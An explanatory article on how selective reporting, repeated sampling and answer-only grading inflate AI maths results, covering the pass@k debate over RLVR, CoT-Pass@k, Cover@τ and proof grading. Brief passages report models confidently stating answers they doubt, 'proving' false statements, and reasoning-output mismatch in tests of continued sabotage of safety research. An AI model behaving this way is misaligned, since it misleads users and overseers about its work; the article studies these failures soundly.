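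In August, OpenAI announced solutions to ten well-known problems. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, noted that the company had put the cost at under $2,000 per problem but had not said how many other problems it had spent money on and failed to solve. OpenAI's Noam Brown, quoted in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, confirmed that there were such failures but did not say how many.

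| Project | Problems tried | Successes | Failures disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, December 2025 | 700 | 13, of which 5 apparently new | Yes, with counts at each stage |
| OpenAI on First Proof, February 2026 | 10 | At least 5 likely correct | Yes, all attempts |
| OpenAI's ten problems, August 2026 | Unknown | 10 | Mentioned without a number |
| Epoch AI's benchmark, September 2026 | 68 | 2 within budget, one attempt each | Yes |

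Epoch AI also counted its less systematic attempts. GPT-6 Astra resolved five conjectures in at least one attempt, at a total cost of over $220,000. It made 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining 63 conjectures, and none succeeded.

Selection can remain even when a report lists every problem tried. In his August 2026 essay *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao complains that the number of attempts, the computing power and the amount of human help often go undisclosed, and points to First Proof's second round as a more controlled test. Four AI systems tried ten new problems, and expert referees accepted at least one system's solution on seven of them. Because that total combines the successes of all four systems, each system alone may have had fewer solutions accepted.

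Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad work alone with pen and paper for four and a half hours on each of two days. In a statement Willison quotes, OpenAI said its model scored 35 out of 42 on the 2025 problems, enough for a gold medal, under the same time limits and without tools or internet. Tao cautioned that an AI tool's apparent capability can vary by several orders of magnitude depending on the resources and help it gets and how people report the results.

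Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* explains that models often generate several solutions and select the strongest, like a team of students who work separately and hand in only their best answer. If six students each had a 30% chance of solving a problem, and could always tell which solution was right, the team would solve it 88% of the time. The Olympiad's president said the organisation could not check how much computing power the companies had used or whether the results were reproducible. A gold-medal score therefore shows that a system can reach that level, but we can't compare it with a student's score without knowing how many solutions the system chose from.

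### Private tests before a public score

Selection also affects comparisons between models. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, shows users two anonymous replies to the same prompt and turns their votes into a score for each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies privately tested many versions and could publish only the best one's score. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in the run-up to Llama 4's release. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

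To measure the effect, researchers submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the margins of error overlapped and the difference was noise. That seems right, but a company would benefit from that noise by publishing only the higher score. If the margins of about 21 points are 95% intervals, choosing the better of two identical copies adds about 6 points on average, and choosing the best of 27 adds about 22.

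Arena estimated a smaller gain, around 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. The simulation by Singh and colleagues does little to settle the size of the gain. They report about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another, and Arena objected that the result depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the versions varied. Real versions differ in quality, so part of any gain comes from choosing a better model.

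Under the April 2026 policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), companies may still test several versions and get the results privately. If they then release one, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough fresh votes have come in. Fresh votes help show whether a high score was luck, just as fresh attempts at a puzzle help show whether a correct answer was a lucky guess. The public still doesn't see how the rejected versions did.

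A lucky score can mislead even if nobody ran a second test. For *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues re-evaluated small reasoning models on competition problems. Scores varied by 5 to 15 percentage points between runs that differed only in the random seed. On a test of 30 problems, one extra correct answer adds more than 3 points. Many published improvements shrank on retesting, and some fell within the range that the original model reached by chance. They recommend averaging at least ten runs. If researchers publish when a single run looks good and keep adjusting when it doesn't, the published scores will be too high even if nobody deliberately hides a result.

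### Embarrassing failures

The same arithmetic applies when people post failures. Suppose a chatbot answers an easy question correctly 98% of the time. If 200 people ask it, there is a 98% chance that at least one gets a wrong answer to post. A screenshot of the mistake is therefore only about 1.02 times as likely if the chatbot fails half the time as if it fails 2% of the time. To find out how often the chatbot makes the mistake, someone has to ask it again in new sessions and leave the screenshot out of the count.

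People post the results that surprise them, such as a right answer to a very hard puzzle or a wrong answer to a simple question. Screenshots therefore tend to make chatbots look better than they are at hard problems and worse at easy ones. This may partly explain why chatbots seem brilliant one moment and stupid the next, though some of that unevenness is surely real.

Some embarrassing failures are quite repeatable. One question that spread widely in 2026 was whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. A model that recommends walking has overlooked that the car has to get there too. HN Showcase lists a small experiment in which someone gave the question to Claude Sonnet 4.5, now an old model, 20 times under each of several prompts. The share of correct answers ranged from 0% to 85%, depending on the prompt. The model failed all 20 times with the worst prompt, but that didn't show that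 it couldn't answer the question.

A posted success can be good evidence of an ability, however many people tried, if the answer is hard enough to guess. Posted failures can't be as convincing because, as Branwen argued, failed samples don't prove that an ability is absent.

### What a post should disclose

The most useful thing a post can include is the total number of attempts, with the number that succeeded. The total should include attempts with abandoned wordings, other models and any similar puzzles the user tried first. Suppose someone reports one correct answer in 12 attempts, after three failed attempts with each of two earlier wordings. The full record is one success in 18 attempts. With a guess rate of 1%, a guesser would do at least that well 16.5% of the time, compared with 1% for the single attempt shown in a screenshot.

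The user should also say why they stopped, such as reaching a number of attempts chosen in advance, getting the first correct answer or hitting a usage limit. Readers who know the total number of attempts can then allow for the stopping rule. Without the total, they at least know that if the user stopped at the first success, any number of failures may have come before it.

Other people can repeat the same test if they have the exact prompt, the model's full name and the settings, including any tools and memory. For an image puzzle, the original file is better than a screenshot.

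Full transcripts of every attempt, including failures, let readers confirm that the sessions were new and that the user gave no hints. The wrong answers also help readers estimate the guess rate. Where Epoch AI has published its model's successful attempts, it links to the full record, including the reasoning and the code the model ran. Few people posting a puzzle will go that far, but many chatbots can create a link to a whole conversation, and 20 links take up little room.

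The easiest improvement is to announce a test before running it. A user who has already had one success can post the puzzle, the correct answer, the settings and a plan to make 20 more attempts, then report all 20 results. If a guess is right 1% of the time, guessing would produce two or more correct answers in 20 attempts only 1.7% of the time, so even two would be fairly strong evidence against guessing.

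## Whether one success in hundreds of attempts shows reasoning ability

A very rare success is hard to interpret even when a full count of attempts removes the selection effect. If a chatbot gets a puzzle right once in 400 attempts, the chance of getting at least one correct answer by luck is below 5% only if each guess has less than about a 1 in 7,800 chance of being right. Even if guessing is that unlikely to succeed and the one correct answer came from sound reasoning, people can disagree about whether the model could solve the puzzle all along.

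Researchers have argued about this since 2025 because it affects what they think training does. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) makes models much more likely to answer mathematics problems correctly at the first attempt. If the *base model*, meaning the same model before that training, can answer the same problems when it has hundreds of attempts, the training may have added no new ability. The argument has three premises:

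1. With enough attempts, the base model gets the right answer to nearly every problem that the RLVR-trained version can answer.
2. For most of these problems, at least one of the base model's correct answers comes from sound reasoning.
3. A model that solves a problem by sound reasoning once in hundreds of attempts has the ability to solve it.

Therefore, RLVR doesn't give a model new abilities, but makes it use the ones it had more reliably.

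Critics have challenged all three premises.

### Estimating pass@k from a limited number of attempts

The formula pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k needs the true success rate p, which nobody knows. Using the observed rate instead gives an estimate that is too low on average. Researchers therefore make n attempts, count the c correct ones, and calculate

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

If c of the n recorded attempts succeed, then C(n − c, k) of the C(n, k) possible groups of k attempts contain only failures. Dividing the first number by the second gives the chance that k attempts picked at random from the record include no success. Each group is a fair trial of pass@k, so the share of groups with at least one success is an unbiased estimate of pass@k.

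For the invented puzzle, with 3 successes in 40 attempts, the estimate for ten attempts is

1 − C(37, 10) / C(40, 10) = 1 − (30 × 29 × 28) / (40 × 39 × 38) ≈ 59%

compared with 54% from putting 7.5% into the simpler formula.

When k equals n, the number of attempts, the pass@k estimate for a problem is 100% if the model solved it at least once and 0% if it never did. A problem that a model got right once in 1,024 attempts scores 0.1% at k = 1 and 100% at k = 1,024. At the right-hand end of a pass@k curve, a problem the model solved once by luck therefore scores the same as one it solved carefully a thousand times.

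### Thousands of attempts from weak models

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) showed how far repeated attempts can raise coverage. As mentioned earlier, the tiny model Pythia-160M's coverage of MATH problems rose from 0.27% with one attempt to 57% with 10,000, perhaps largely through guessing.

The Pythia models did far worse at programming. On CodeContests, a set of competition problems where a program must pass a series of tests, all eight scored zero even with 10,000 attempts per problem. Brown and colleagues suggest that the models had seen little code in training. That may well be right, but we would also expect this result if much of their success in mathematics was luck, because a model is far less likely to produce a working program by accident than a correct number.

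Another small model, Gemma-2B, solved 0.02% of CodeContests problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000 attempts, and guessing is not a plausible explanation for that gain. The gain must have come from a small group of problems, because if every problem had the same 0.02% success rate, 10,000 attempts would have solved 86% of them.

The researchers read correct answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to school mathematics problems and found sound reasoning less often on problems the model rarely got right. For problems with a success rate above 75%, all 30 chains of thought they read were sound, compared with 11 of 15 for problems with a rate of 10% or lower. Three of the four unsound chains came from a problem whose official answer was wrong, so the model could match it only by making a mistake.

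### The case that the ability was already there

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with their RLVR-trained versions on six sets of mathematics problems. Most were Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained versions did much better with one attempt per problem (k = 1), but the base models caught up and usually overtook them within tens to hundreds of attempts. On one set, Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine percentage points at k = 128.

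In one experiment they followed Qwen2.5-7B through training and tested it on 821 competition problems that it had not trained on:

| Stage of training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

As training went on, the model became more reliable overall, but the number of problems it solved at least once fell. Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes the model more likely to produce some solutions that the base model could already reach, but causes it to lose others.

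Their claim that the crossover is consistent across all their benchmarks is too strong. When they compared six training algorithms on 500 MATH problems, all six trained models scored slightly higher than the base model at k = 256, by 0.2 to 1.2 points. On the 821 competition problems, three of the six scored higher than the base model.

A crossover also compares only totals, so the base model could solve more problems overall and still miss some that the trained model can solve. To check this, the researchers listed which of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME each version of Qwen2.5-7B had solved. The base model had solved 23, including all 19 that the trained model had solved. In a sample of coding problems, the base model had solved 23 and the trained model 20, including one that the base model had not.

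They then examined whether the trained model's reasoning was new to the base model. They took 16 of the trained model's replies to each of two AIME problems and calculated their *perplexity*, which measures how improbable a text's tokens are, on average, under the base model. The replies scored about the same as those the base model was most likely to write. Two problems is a very small sample, and an average can stay almost unchanged even when the decisive step is very improbable. If the decisive token in a 1,000-token reply had a probability of 1 in 1,000, it would raise the perplexity by only 0.7%.

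Their result for *distillation*, which trains a model on reasoning written by a stronger one, is more persuasive. A distilled model scored clearly higher than its base model at every k they tested. So pass@k can show a gain at large k, and the lack of one after RLVR needs some explanation.

### Checking the rare successes by hand

A base model could overtake a trained one just by guessing many times. To test for this, Yue and colleagues read the replies to problems that a model had answered correctly at least once but in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had 25 such problems, and 24 of them had at least one correct answer with a sound chain of thought. The same was true of 23 of the trained model's 25 problems.

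Guessing is a bigger worry on the AIME, where every answer is a whole number below 1,000. The researchers first asked Qwen2.5-7B to answer the 30 problems from 2024 directly, without written reasoning. They set aside 12 as guessable because the model got them right occasionally, but less than 5% of the time. The pass@k curves for the other 18 followed much the same pattern as before. The base model had rarely answered seven of these 18 correctly. Its reasoning on one of the seven had too many gaps to judge, but it produced at least one sound chain of reasoning for five of the other six. The trained model did so for four of six.

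This is good evidence that base models sometimes properly solve problems that they nearly always get wrong, but it doesn't show what share of the correct answers were sound. With 1,024 attempts at an AIME problem, a success rate just under 5% means up to 51 correct answers, and one sound chain among them is enough to pass the check. Pass@128 would be 99.9% if we counted all 51 answers, but 12.5% if we counted only the sound one. At k = 1,024, both figures would be 100%. The hand check therefore supports the right-hand end of the curve, but can't show how much lucky guesses raised the middle, where the curves often cross.

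It can also be hard to say whether a chain of reasoning is sound. One AIME problem asks how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of the items it lists. Yue and colleagues present the base model's reply to it as an example of a correct response. The model found the right equation, but added 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. Both totals were 100 too low, and the model subtracted one from the other, so the errors cancelled and it got the correct answer, 73. The method was sound, but the model reached the right answer by luck.

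### Counting only answers with sound reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that ordinary pass@k gives base models credit for lucky answers. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought are correct. If d of the n attempts pass both checks, the estimate is

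CoT-Pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − d, k) / C(n, k)

which is the earlier formula with d in place of c.

DAPO-Qwen-32B is a version of Qwen2.5-32B trained by RLVR on about 17,000 mathematics problems. By ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained one as k increased, as Yue and colleagues had found. By CoT-Pass@k, the trained model led at every k up to 1,024 on the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams. The gap was larger on the 2025 exam, which came out after the base model's training data ended, so recall is unlikely to have affected that result.

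The stricter count removes correct answers reached through faulty reasoning, as in one of their examples. The problem concerns rhombuses whose corners lie on a hyperbola and whose diagonals cross at the origin. The base model treated the rhombus as a square and placed the crossing point away from the origin, contradicting the problem. It then solved the resulting equation and got 480, the correct answer.

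The lead was small on MATH-500 and AMC23, where the base model could solve most problems with sound reasoning given enough attempts, and there was none on Minerva. Wen and colleagues also tested a model that had been distilled before RLVR, and found no clear gap at large k on either AIME exam, even when they counted only answers reached by sound reasoning. Their main positive result in mathematics therefore comes from one pair of models and 60 problems.

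They also offer a reason to expect RLVR to improve reasoning, even though it rewards only final answers. Suppose a share q of attempts use sound reasoning. Sound attempts reach the correct answer with probability α and unsound ones with probability β, so the average reward is qα + (1 − q)β. On average, a sound attempt scores (1 − q)(α − β) above this, and an unsound one scores q(α − β) below it. With q = 20%, α = 90% and β = 10%, these differences are 64 and 16 percentage points, so training should make sound reasoning more common.

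This works only while α is greater than β. On a problem where a faulty shortcut leads to the right answer more often than careful work does, the same training would reinforce the shortcut. The argument also doesn't show that the improvement carries over to new problems. Wen and colleagues repeated the training and looked at problems the model had learned to answer correctly almost every time. On a typical one, only about 70% of the correct answers had reasoning that passed their check.

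### Using a model as the judge

A language model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, did the check because there were too many replies for people to read. It judged each chain of reasoning three times, and the researchers reported results under three rules: at least one approval, a majority, or all three.

The choice of rule can matter a great deal when k is large. Suppose a base model gives 20 correct answers with unsound reasoning to a problem, and the judge wrongly approves an unsound chain 10% of the time. If the judge's three verdicts on each chain are independent, the chance that at least one of the 20 is approved is 2% when all three verdicts must agree, 43% with a majority and 99.8% with a single approval. The verdicts probably aren't independent, since the same model may overlook the same error each time, so even the strictest rule gives less protection than the 2% figure suggests.

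Wrong approvals would mostly help the base model, which reaches more correct answers through bad reasoning, while wrong rejections would hurt it. If the judge rejects a sound chain 30% of the time, and all three verdicts must agree, only 34% of sound chains pass. A trained model with 300 sound solutions to a problem would still get credit for solving it, but a base model with only one would be denied credit about two times out of three. Wrong rejections could therefore create a gap at large k where none existed.

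Wen and colleagues guarded against this by reading cases where a model had a few correct answers and the judge had rejected all of them. They agreed that the errors the judge found were serious. Those were the right cases to check, but they also acknowledge that the judge can make mistakes and call their reliance on it a key limitation. They instructed it to look for calculation errors and missing steps, so it would probably reject the reply about the 900 residents. Some of the answers that CoT-Pass@k excludes may be untidy solutions rather than guesses.

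The results still show that much of the base model's success on hard AIME problems probably came from faulty reasoning, but they don't show that the trained model can solve problems the base model could never solve.

### Requiring a minimum success rate

Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, object to using very large k. If p is greater than zero, (1 − p)^k shrinks towards zero as k grows, so pass@k approaches 100%. Given enough attempts, a model with any chance of answering each problem correctly will appear to solve them all.

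One set of probability problems shows how guessing can succeed over many attempts, because its correct answers take only 30 different values. The base model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, solved every problem at least once when given 8,192 attempts per problem. Someone picking evenly among the 30 values would solve about 99% of the problems with 136 guesses at each.

Yue and colleagues themselves point out that random tokens would eventually spell out a correct solution given unlimited attempts. That alone is a weak objection to their work, since randomly generating a long proof could take longer than the age of the universe. The objection matters when answers are short enough to guess within the number of attempts researchers actually make.

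Dragoi and colleagues propose a different measure, Cover@τ, which is the share of problems that a model solves with a success rate of at least τ. Suppose one model has a 50% success rate on every problem, while another always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. On pass@10, the first model scores 99.9% and the second still scores 50%. Cover@0.8 reverses the order, with 0% for the first and 50% for the second.

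Pass@k turns out to be a weighted average of Cover@τ. For a single problem with success rate p,

1 − (1 − p)^k = ∫₀^p k(1 − τ)^(k−1) dτ

because the right-hand side is the integral of the left-hand side's derivative. The integral includes a threshold τ only if p is at least τ, which is also the condition for the problem to count towards Cover@τ. Averaging over all problems therefore gives

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) × Cover@τ dτ

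The weights k(1 − τ)^(k−1) form a Beta(1, k) distribution, a standard probability distribution on 0 to 1. At k = 1 all thresholds have equal weight. As k grows, the weight shifts towards lower thresholds, and at k = 256 about 95% of it lies on thresholds below 1.2%. Pass@256 therefore mostly measures how many problems a model gets right at least about once in a hundred attempts, and hardly depends on whether it gets them right 5% or 95% of the time.

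The researchers trained models on five kinds of generated math problems and tested them on versions that differed from the training problems. The table gives the averages for the base model, ordinary GRPO training, and KL-Cov, a variant designed to keep a model's answers from becoming too uniform.

| Model | Pass@1 | Cover@0.2 | Cover@0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8.3% | 14.9% | 1.1% |
| GRPO | 17.9% | 22.7% | 12.0% |
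| KL-Cov | 28.3% | 33.6% | 23.3% |

The base model solved about one problem in seven at least a fifth of the time, but almost none reliably. After training with KL-Cov, the model reliably solved 23.3% of the problems, a larger share than the base model solved even a fifth of the time. So training also helped with problems that the base model solved less than a fifth of the time.

Cover@τ, like any other threshold on the success rate, doesn't separate guessing from solving. Dragoi and colleagues instead challenge the premise that one sound solution in hundreds of attempts amounts to an ability. They make a strong case that it isn't a reliable ability, but Yue and colleagues never claimed that it was reliable.

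### Coding problems

Lucky guesses are less of a concern in coding, because a program that passes a good set of tests is very unlikely to be one. Yue and colleagues found much the same pattern in coding as in mathematics, including with DeepCoder-14B, which they describe as the strongest open RLVR-trained coding model at the time. This suggests that a base model's rare successes can be real solutions.

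Wen and colleagues found the opposite with other models. They tested AceReason-Nemotron-7B on six versions of LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition programming problems, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. On most versions, it stayed ahead of the distilled model it was trained from. A second trained model, Skywork-OR1-7B, also stayed ahead on the latest version, and the difference with many attempts came entirely from the medium and hard problems.

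Guessing explains neither coding result, so the two results still conflict on the first premise, that the base model can answer nearly everything the trained one can. Whether the premise holds may depend on the model and its training. *Agents*, models that work in several steps and use tools, are another exception. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that on one of three kinds of task, the base model was slightly ahead at k = 1, but the trained model was four points ahead at k = 64.

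Coding tests can also misjudge answers. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults to repair, had tests that could pass the same code on one run and fail it on another. Some faulty repairs passed by luck, and 250 attempts per problem give many chances for that to happen. They also found that the tests for 35 of 122 CodeContests problems rejected at least one solution that the collection lists as correct.

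### Retesting the crossover in 2026

Both sides had mostly accepted that the curves cross. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, checked whether the crossings could be due to chance. The points on a pass@k curve all come from the same attempts, so a base model's lead at every k from 60 to 128 is not 69 independent pieces of evidence. Yang counts a crossover as real only if the trained model is clearly ahead at some small k and clearly behind at a larger one, using a 95% confidence band that covers the whole curve at once.

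Yang retested four of the trained models that Yue and colleagues had used, on a different set of 1,000 problems. All four curves crossed, at values of k between 25 and 74. Only one crossing passed the test, narrowly, and none passed after a correction for testing several models. The crossings could still be real. For a similar small crossover in another model, Yang calculated that 1,000 problems would give only a 21% chance of detecting any loss at large k, and that an 80% chance would take about 8,000.

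The maximum length of a reply also affects the result. Base models often write longer and less orderly chains of thought, so a tight limit cuts off more of them before they reach an answer. On the same 1,000 problems, one pair of models showed no crossover with a limit of 8,000 tokens, an uncertain one with 16,000 and a clear one with 32,000. The 8,000-token limit cut off 31% of the base model's replies and 12% of the trained model's.

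With the longest limit and 1,060 new competition problems, Yang found clear crossovers in two small models but not in two larger ones:

| Trained model | Lead over base model at k = 1 | Lead at k = 128 | Clear crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 7.6 points | −2.0 points | Yes |
| ProRL-1.5B | 11.4 points | −2.1 points | Yes |
| AceReason-7B | 5.3 points | 0.8 points | No |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 3.7 points | −0.1 points | No |

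The models differ in training as well as size, so size may not be the reason.

Where the small models fell behind, the loss came from about 3% of the problems, which the base model had solved at least once in 128 attempts and the trained model never solved. Over half of the trained models' replies to these problems gave the same wrong answer. Most other hard problems became easier. The base model solved two of the 2024 AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts each. After training, ProRL solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other. Because RLVR had opposite effects on two equally hard problems, it did more than make the model repeat its existing abilities more often.

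Yang scored only final answers, so some of the problems that the trained models "lost" may have been lucky guesses by the base model, though at least one probably wasn't. The base model reached the correct answer, 179/250, by correctly counting some overlapping regions. In 125 of 128 attempts, the trained model answered 89/125 (178/250), which is the result of ignoring the overlap.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also reports that ordinary RLVR raised pass@256 on some tests and lowered it on others, leaving the average slightly below the base model's. *Deep Dense Exploration for LLM Reinforcement Learning via Pivot-Driven Resampling* (2026) found the crossover again on GSM8K, where the base model scored 91.4% at k = 128 and the trained one 88.4%. A model trained with a modified method that explores more alternatives scored 92.9%, so the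 loss seems avoidable.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through training. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but more went from solvable to unsolvable, so the total fell despite the gains. If these gains are real, the first premise is false for those problems, even where the base model solves more problems in total.

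But some of this movement would happen without any training. A model that solves a problem 0.2% of the time has a 60% chance of failing all 256 attempts, and a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in another 256. A problem that the base model solved exactly once could just as easily drop to zero. To show that training made a problem solvable, researchers need a trained success rate well above the highest rate consistent with the base model's failures. By the rule of three, 256 failures in 256 attempts are consistent with a success rate of up to about 1.2%. A rise from 0 successes to 1 in 256 attempts is therefore not convincing, but a rise to 100 is.

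It is unclear how far this applies to the strongest current models. *LUMOS* (2026) compared models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and found that RLVR's advantage over training on worked examples was much smaller at 32 billion. The paper suggests that RLVR builds real reasoning ability in small models but mainly makes larger ones more efficient at finding solutions they could already produce. None of the pass@k comparisons described here used a model with more than 32 billion parameters. Outsiders can't easily run the same test on a leading commercial chatbot because they would need the version from before RLVR, which companies seldom release.

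## Checking how the answer was reached

A tester can't tell from 3 correct answers in 40 attempts whether a model occasionally solves the puzzle or narrows the options to 13 and picks one at random. The tester can check by reading the reasoning behind the three correct answers, and by changing the puzzle to see whether the model's answer changes with it.

A toy puzzle illustrates both checks. Anna's locker has a three-digit number that ends in 7 and is divisible by 7 and by 11. What is the number? Without the requirement that 11 divide it, there are 13 possibilities, from 147 to 987. Only 847 is also divisible by 11. Any current chatbot should solve this easily, but suppose that some model often fails to apply the last requirement and answers 847 in 3 of 40 attempts.

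### Reading the successful attempts

The tester should first find the step that determines the answer, which here is narrowing 13 numbers to one. A reply might list all 13 correctly and then add that only 847 fits. If the reply shows no division by 11, a guess would have produced the same text one time in 13. A reply that includes 847 = 11 × 77 is much better evidence, because none of the other 12 numbers is a multiple of 11.

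The tester should then check that step separately and check that the final answer follows from it. In the problem about the 900 residents, two wrong totals gave the right difference, and a reader who only skimmed the method would have missed the errors.

The failed attempts are useful for comparison. Suppose that 4 of the 40 attempts try dividing by 11, and that all three successes are among those four. If dividing had nothing to do with success, that would happen about once in 2,470 sets of attempts, since only 4 of the 9,880 possible trios fall entirely within the group. But if the chatbot also claims to divide by 11 in several failed attempts, and confidently reports that 637 or 217 works, the successes look more like luck. Whoever sorts the attempts should do so without seeing the final answers, because it is easy to find something that three replies have in common and decide afterwards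 that it was the key idea.

Finally, the tester can run new attempts that ask for a proof or a checkable intermediate result, such as the remainder when each of the 13 numbers is divided by 11. The model is very unlikely to get all 13 remainders right by guessing. The new request may also help the model, so these attempts should be counted separately. Asking for an explanation in the same conversation is less useful, because the model already has the answer and can build an argument to fit it.

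### Grading whole proofs

A correct final answer to a mathematics competition problem can hide a large gap in the reasoning. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem that asks for every strictly increasing function g that takes all real values and satisfies g(g(x)) = g(x) + 20x. OpenAI's o3 tried straight lines, found that g(x) = 5x works, and declared it the only solution. The answer is correct, but o3 never considered functions that aren't straight lines, which is the hard part of the problem. Its solution would get full marks on a test that checks only answers, but few or none from an olympiad jury.

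In spring 2025, reasoning models were matching top human contestants on competitions such as the AIME, where only the final number counts. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 of these models on the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which require full proofs. Each model tried each problem four times, and two experienced judges marked every solution out of seven points. The best model scored 30%, and seven of the 11 scored below 5%. One of the 168 solutions from those seven models received full marks.

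Part of the drop came from the problems, which are harder than the AIME's, so the judges' notes are better evidence of how the models reasoned. The most common fault was flawed logic, such as an unjustified leap. Some models called a crucial step trivial and skipped it. Models also assumed that patterns found in small cases always held, which often works when only the answer counts. They claimed to have solved the problem in all but two attempts, in which o3 conceded that it could not produce a rigorous solution.

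Checking only final answers can also miss correct reasoning. In one attempt, the model QwQ correctly worked out that all even numbers satisfied a condition, then gave its final answer as just 2. Petrov and colleagues blame training that rewards a single boxed answer.

Proof scores have risen enormously since then. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), from the team behind the testing site MathArena, reports results for the 2026 USAMO alongside scores on problems that need only an answer:

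| Model | Final-answer problems | USAMO 2026 proofs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 98.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.3% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 74.4% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 76.1% | 60.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3% | 47.0% |

Models with similar answer scores can have very different proof scores. Claude Opus 4.6 was four points behind GPT-5.4 on answers but 48 points behind on proofs. The two columns cover different problems, though, so a gap between a model's answer and proof scores doesn't measure guessing.

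Claude Opus 5 scored 42 out of 42 on the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). The model wrote four solutions to each problem without tools, and a panel of three AI models accepted all 24. Human experts then marked one solution per problem. Anthropic had specified which one beforehand, so nobody could pick the best of the four. The model could not plausibly have recalled the answers, because its knowledge cutoff was in May and the contest took place in mid-July.

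Research problems were harder for the models of mid-2026. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that in the second round of First Proof, the best system solved six or seven of ten problems and ChatGPT-5.5 Pro solved four or five. The scores are ranges because paid experts accepted proofs with minor, easily repaired flaws, and some proofs were borderline. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) gives the best score as six. So even specialists can't always settle whether a proof is sound.

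### Who checks the reasoning

Few people who test a chatbot have access to an olympiad jury. Another chatbot can mark the answers instead, but it may score them too generously. In 2025, Petrov and colleagues gave o3-mini and Claude 3.7 the marking scheme and a correct solution, yet the two models still inflated some scores by a factor of up to 22. Newer models mark better, but their accuracy varies. On the 2026 USAMO, GPT-5.4 gave Claude Opus 4.6 the same 47.0% as the human markers, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gave it 66.1%.

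A proof also needs to be checked, because models will readily "prove" false statements. The MathArena team altered statements from recent research papers to make them false and asked models to prove them. A model passed if it said that the statement was false or that it couldn't prove it. GPT-5.5 passed 72% of the time, but many other models passed less than 20% of the time. GPT-5.4 passed only 38% of the time, although it scored 95% on the olympiad proofs.

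A tester can try the same thing on a small scale by asking the model to prove that one of its wrong answers is correct. If the argument for 637 reads as smoothly as the one for 847, a smooth argument is no evidence that the model solved the puzzle. For a puzzle as short as the locker one, checking by hand is faster than setting up any of this.

### What written reasoning can hide

A sound argument shows one way to reach the answer, but the model may not have reached it that way. It may have settled on the answer early, perhaps from memory, and then written steps that lead to it. A reader can't easily tell the difference, since the text would look much the same.

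A chatbot's reply may also leave out its doubts. Anthropic reports a surprising number of cases in which Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. In one transcript from its training, the model found two defensible answers to a probability problem, 1/3 and 2/5. It switched between them 30 times and at one point put the odds at 50-50. Someone who saw only a tidy solution ending in the right fraction would think the model had solved the problem, although its final choice was close to a guess. Many chatbots show users only a summary of their reasoning, or none of it.

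Models differ in how often their reasoning and output disagree. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, the two disagreed in 1.6% of cases for Claude Opus 5 and 15.6% for Claude Mythos 5. The tests checked whether a model would continue sabotaging safety research, so the figures may not apply to puzzles.

Bad reasoning doesn't prove that an answer was lucky, either. If a model gives a long, hard-to-guess answer with a muddled explanation, it probably did some of the work without writing it down, or remembered the answer. CoT-Pass@k, which counts an attempt only if its reasoning is also correct, would reject the answer in both cases. So it helps to have a test that doesn't depend on the model's explanation.

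### Changing the puzzle

If someone changes the 11 in the locker puzzle to 13, the answer becomes 637. If they change Anna's name to Omar, it stays at 847. Solving, guessing and recall lead to different results:

| Change | Solver | Guesser | Recaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| New name or wording | Gives 847 as often as before | Gives 847 as often as before | Gives 847, if it still recognises the puzzle |
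| 11 becomes 13 | Gives 637 | Gives 847 as often as before | Gives 847 |

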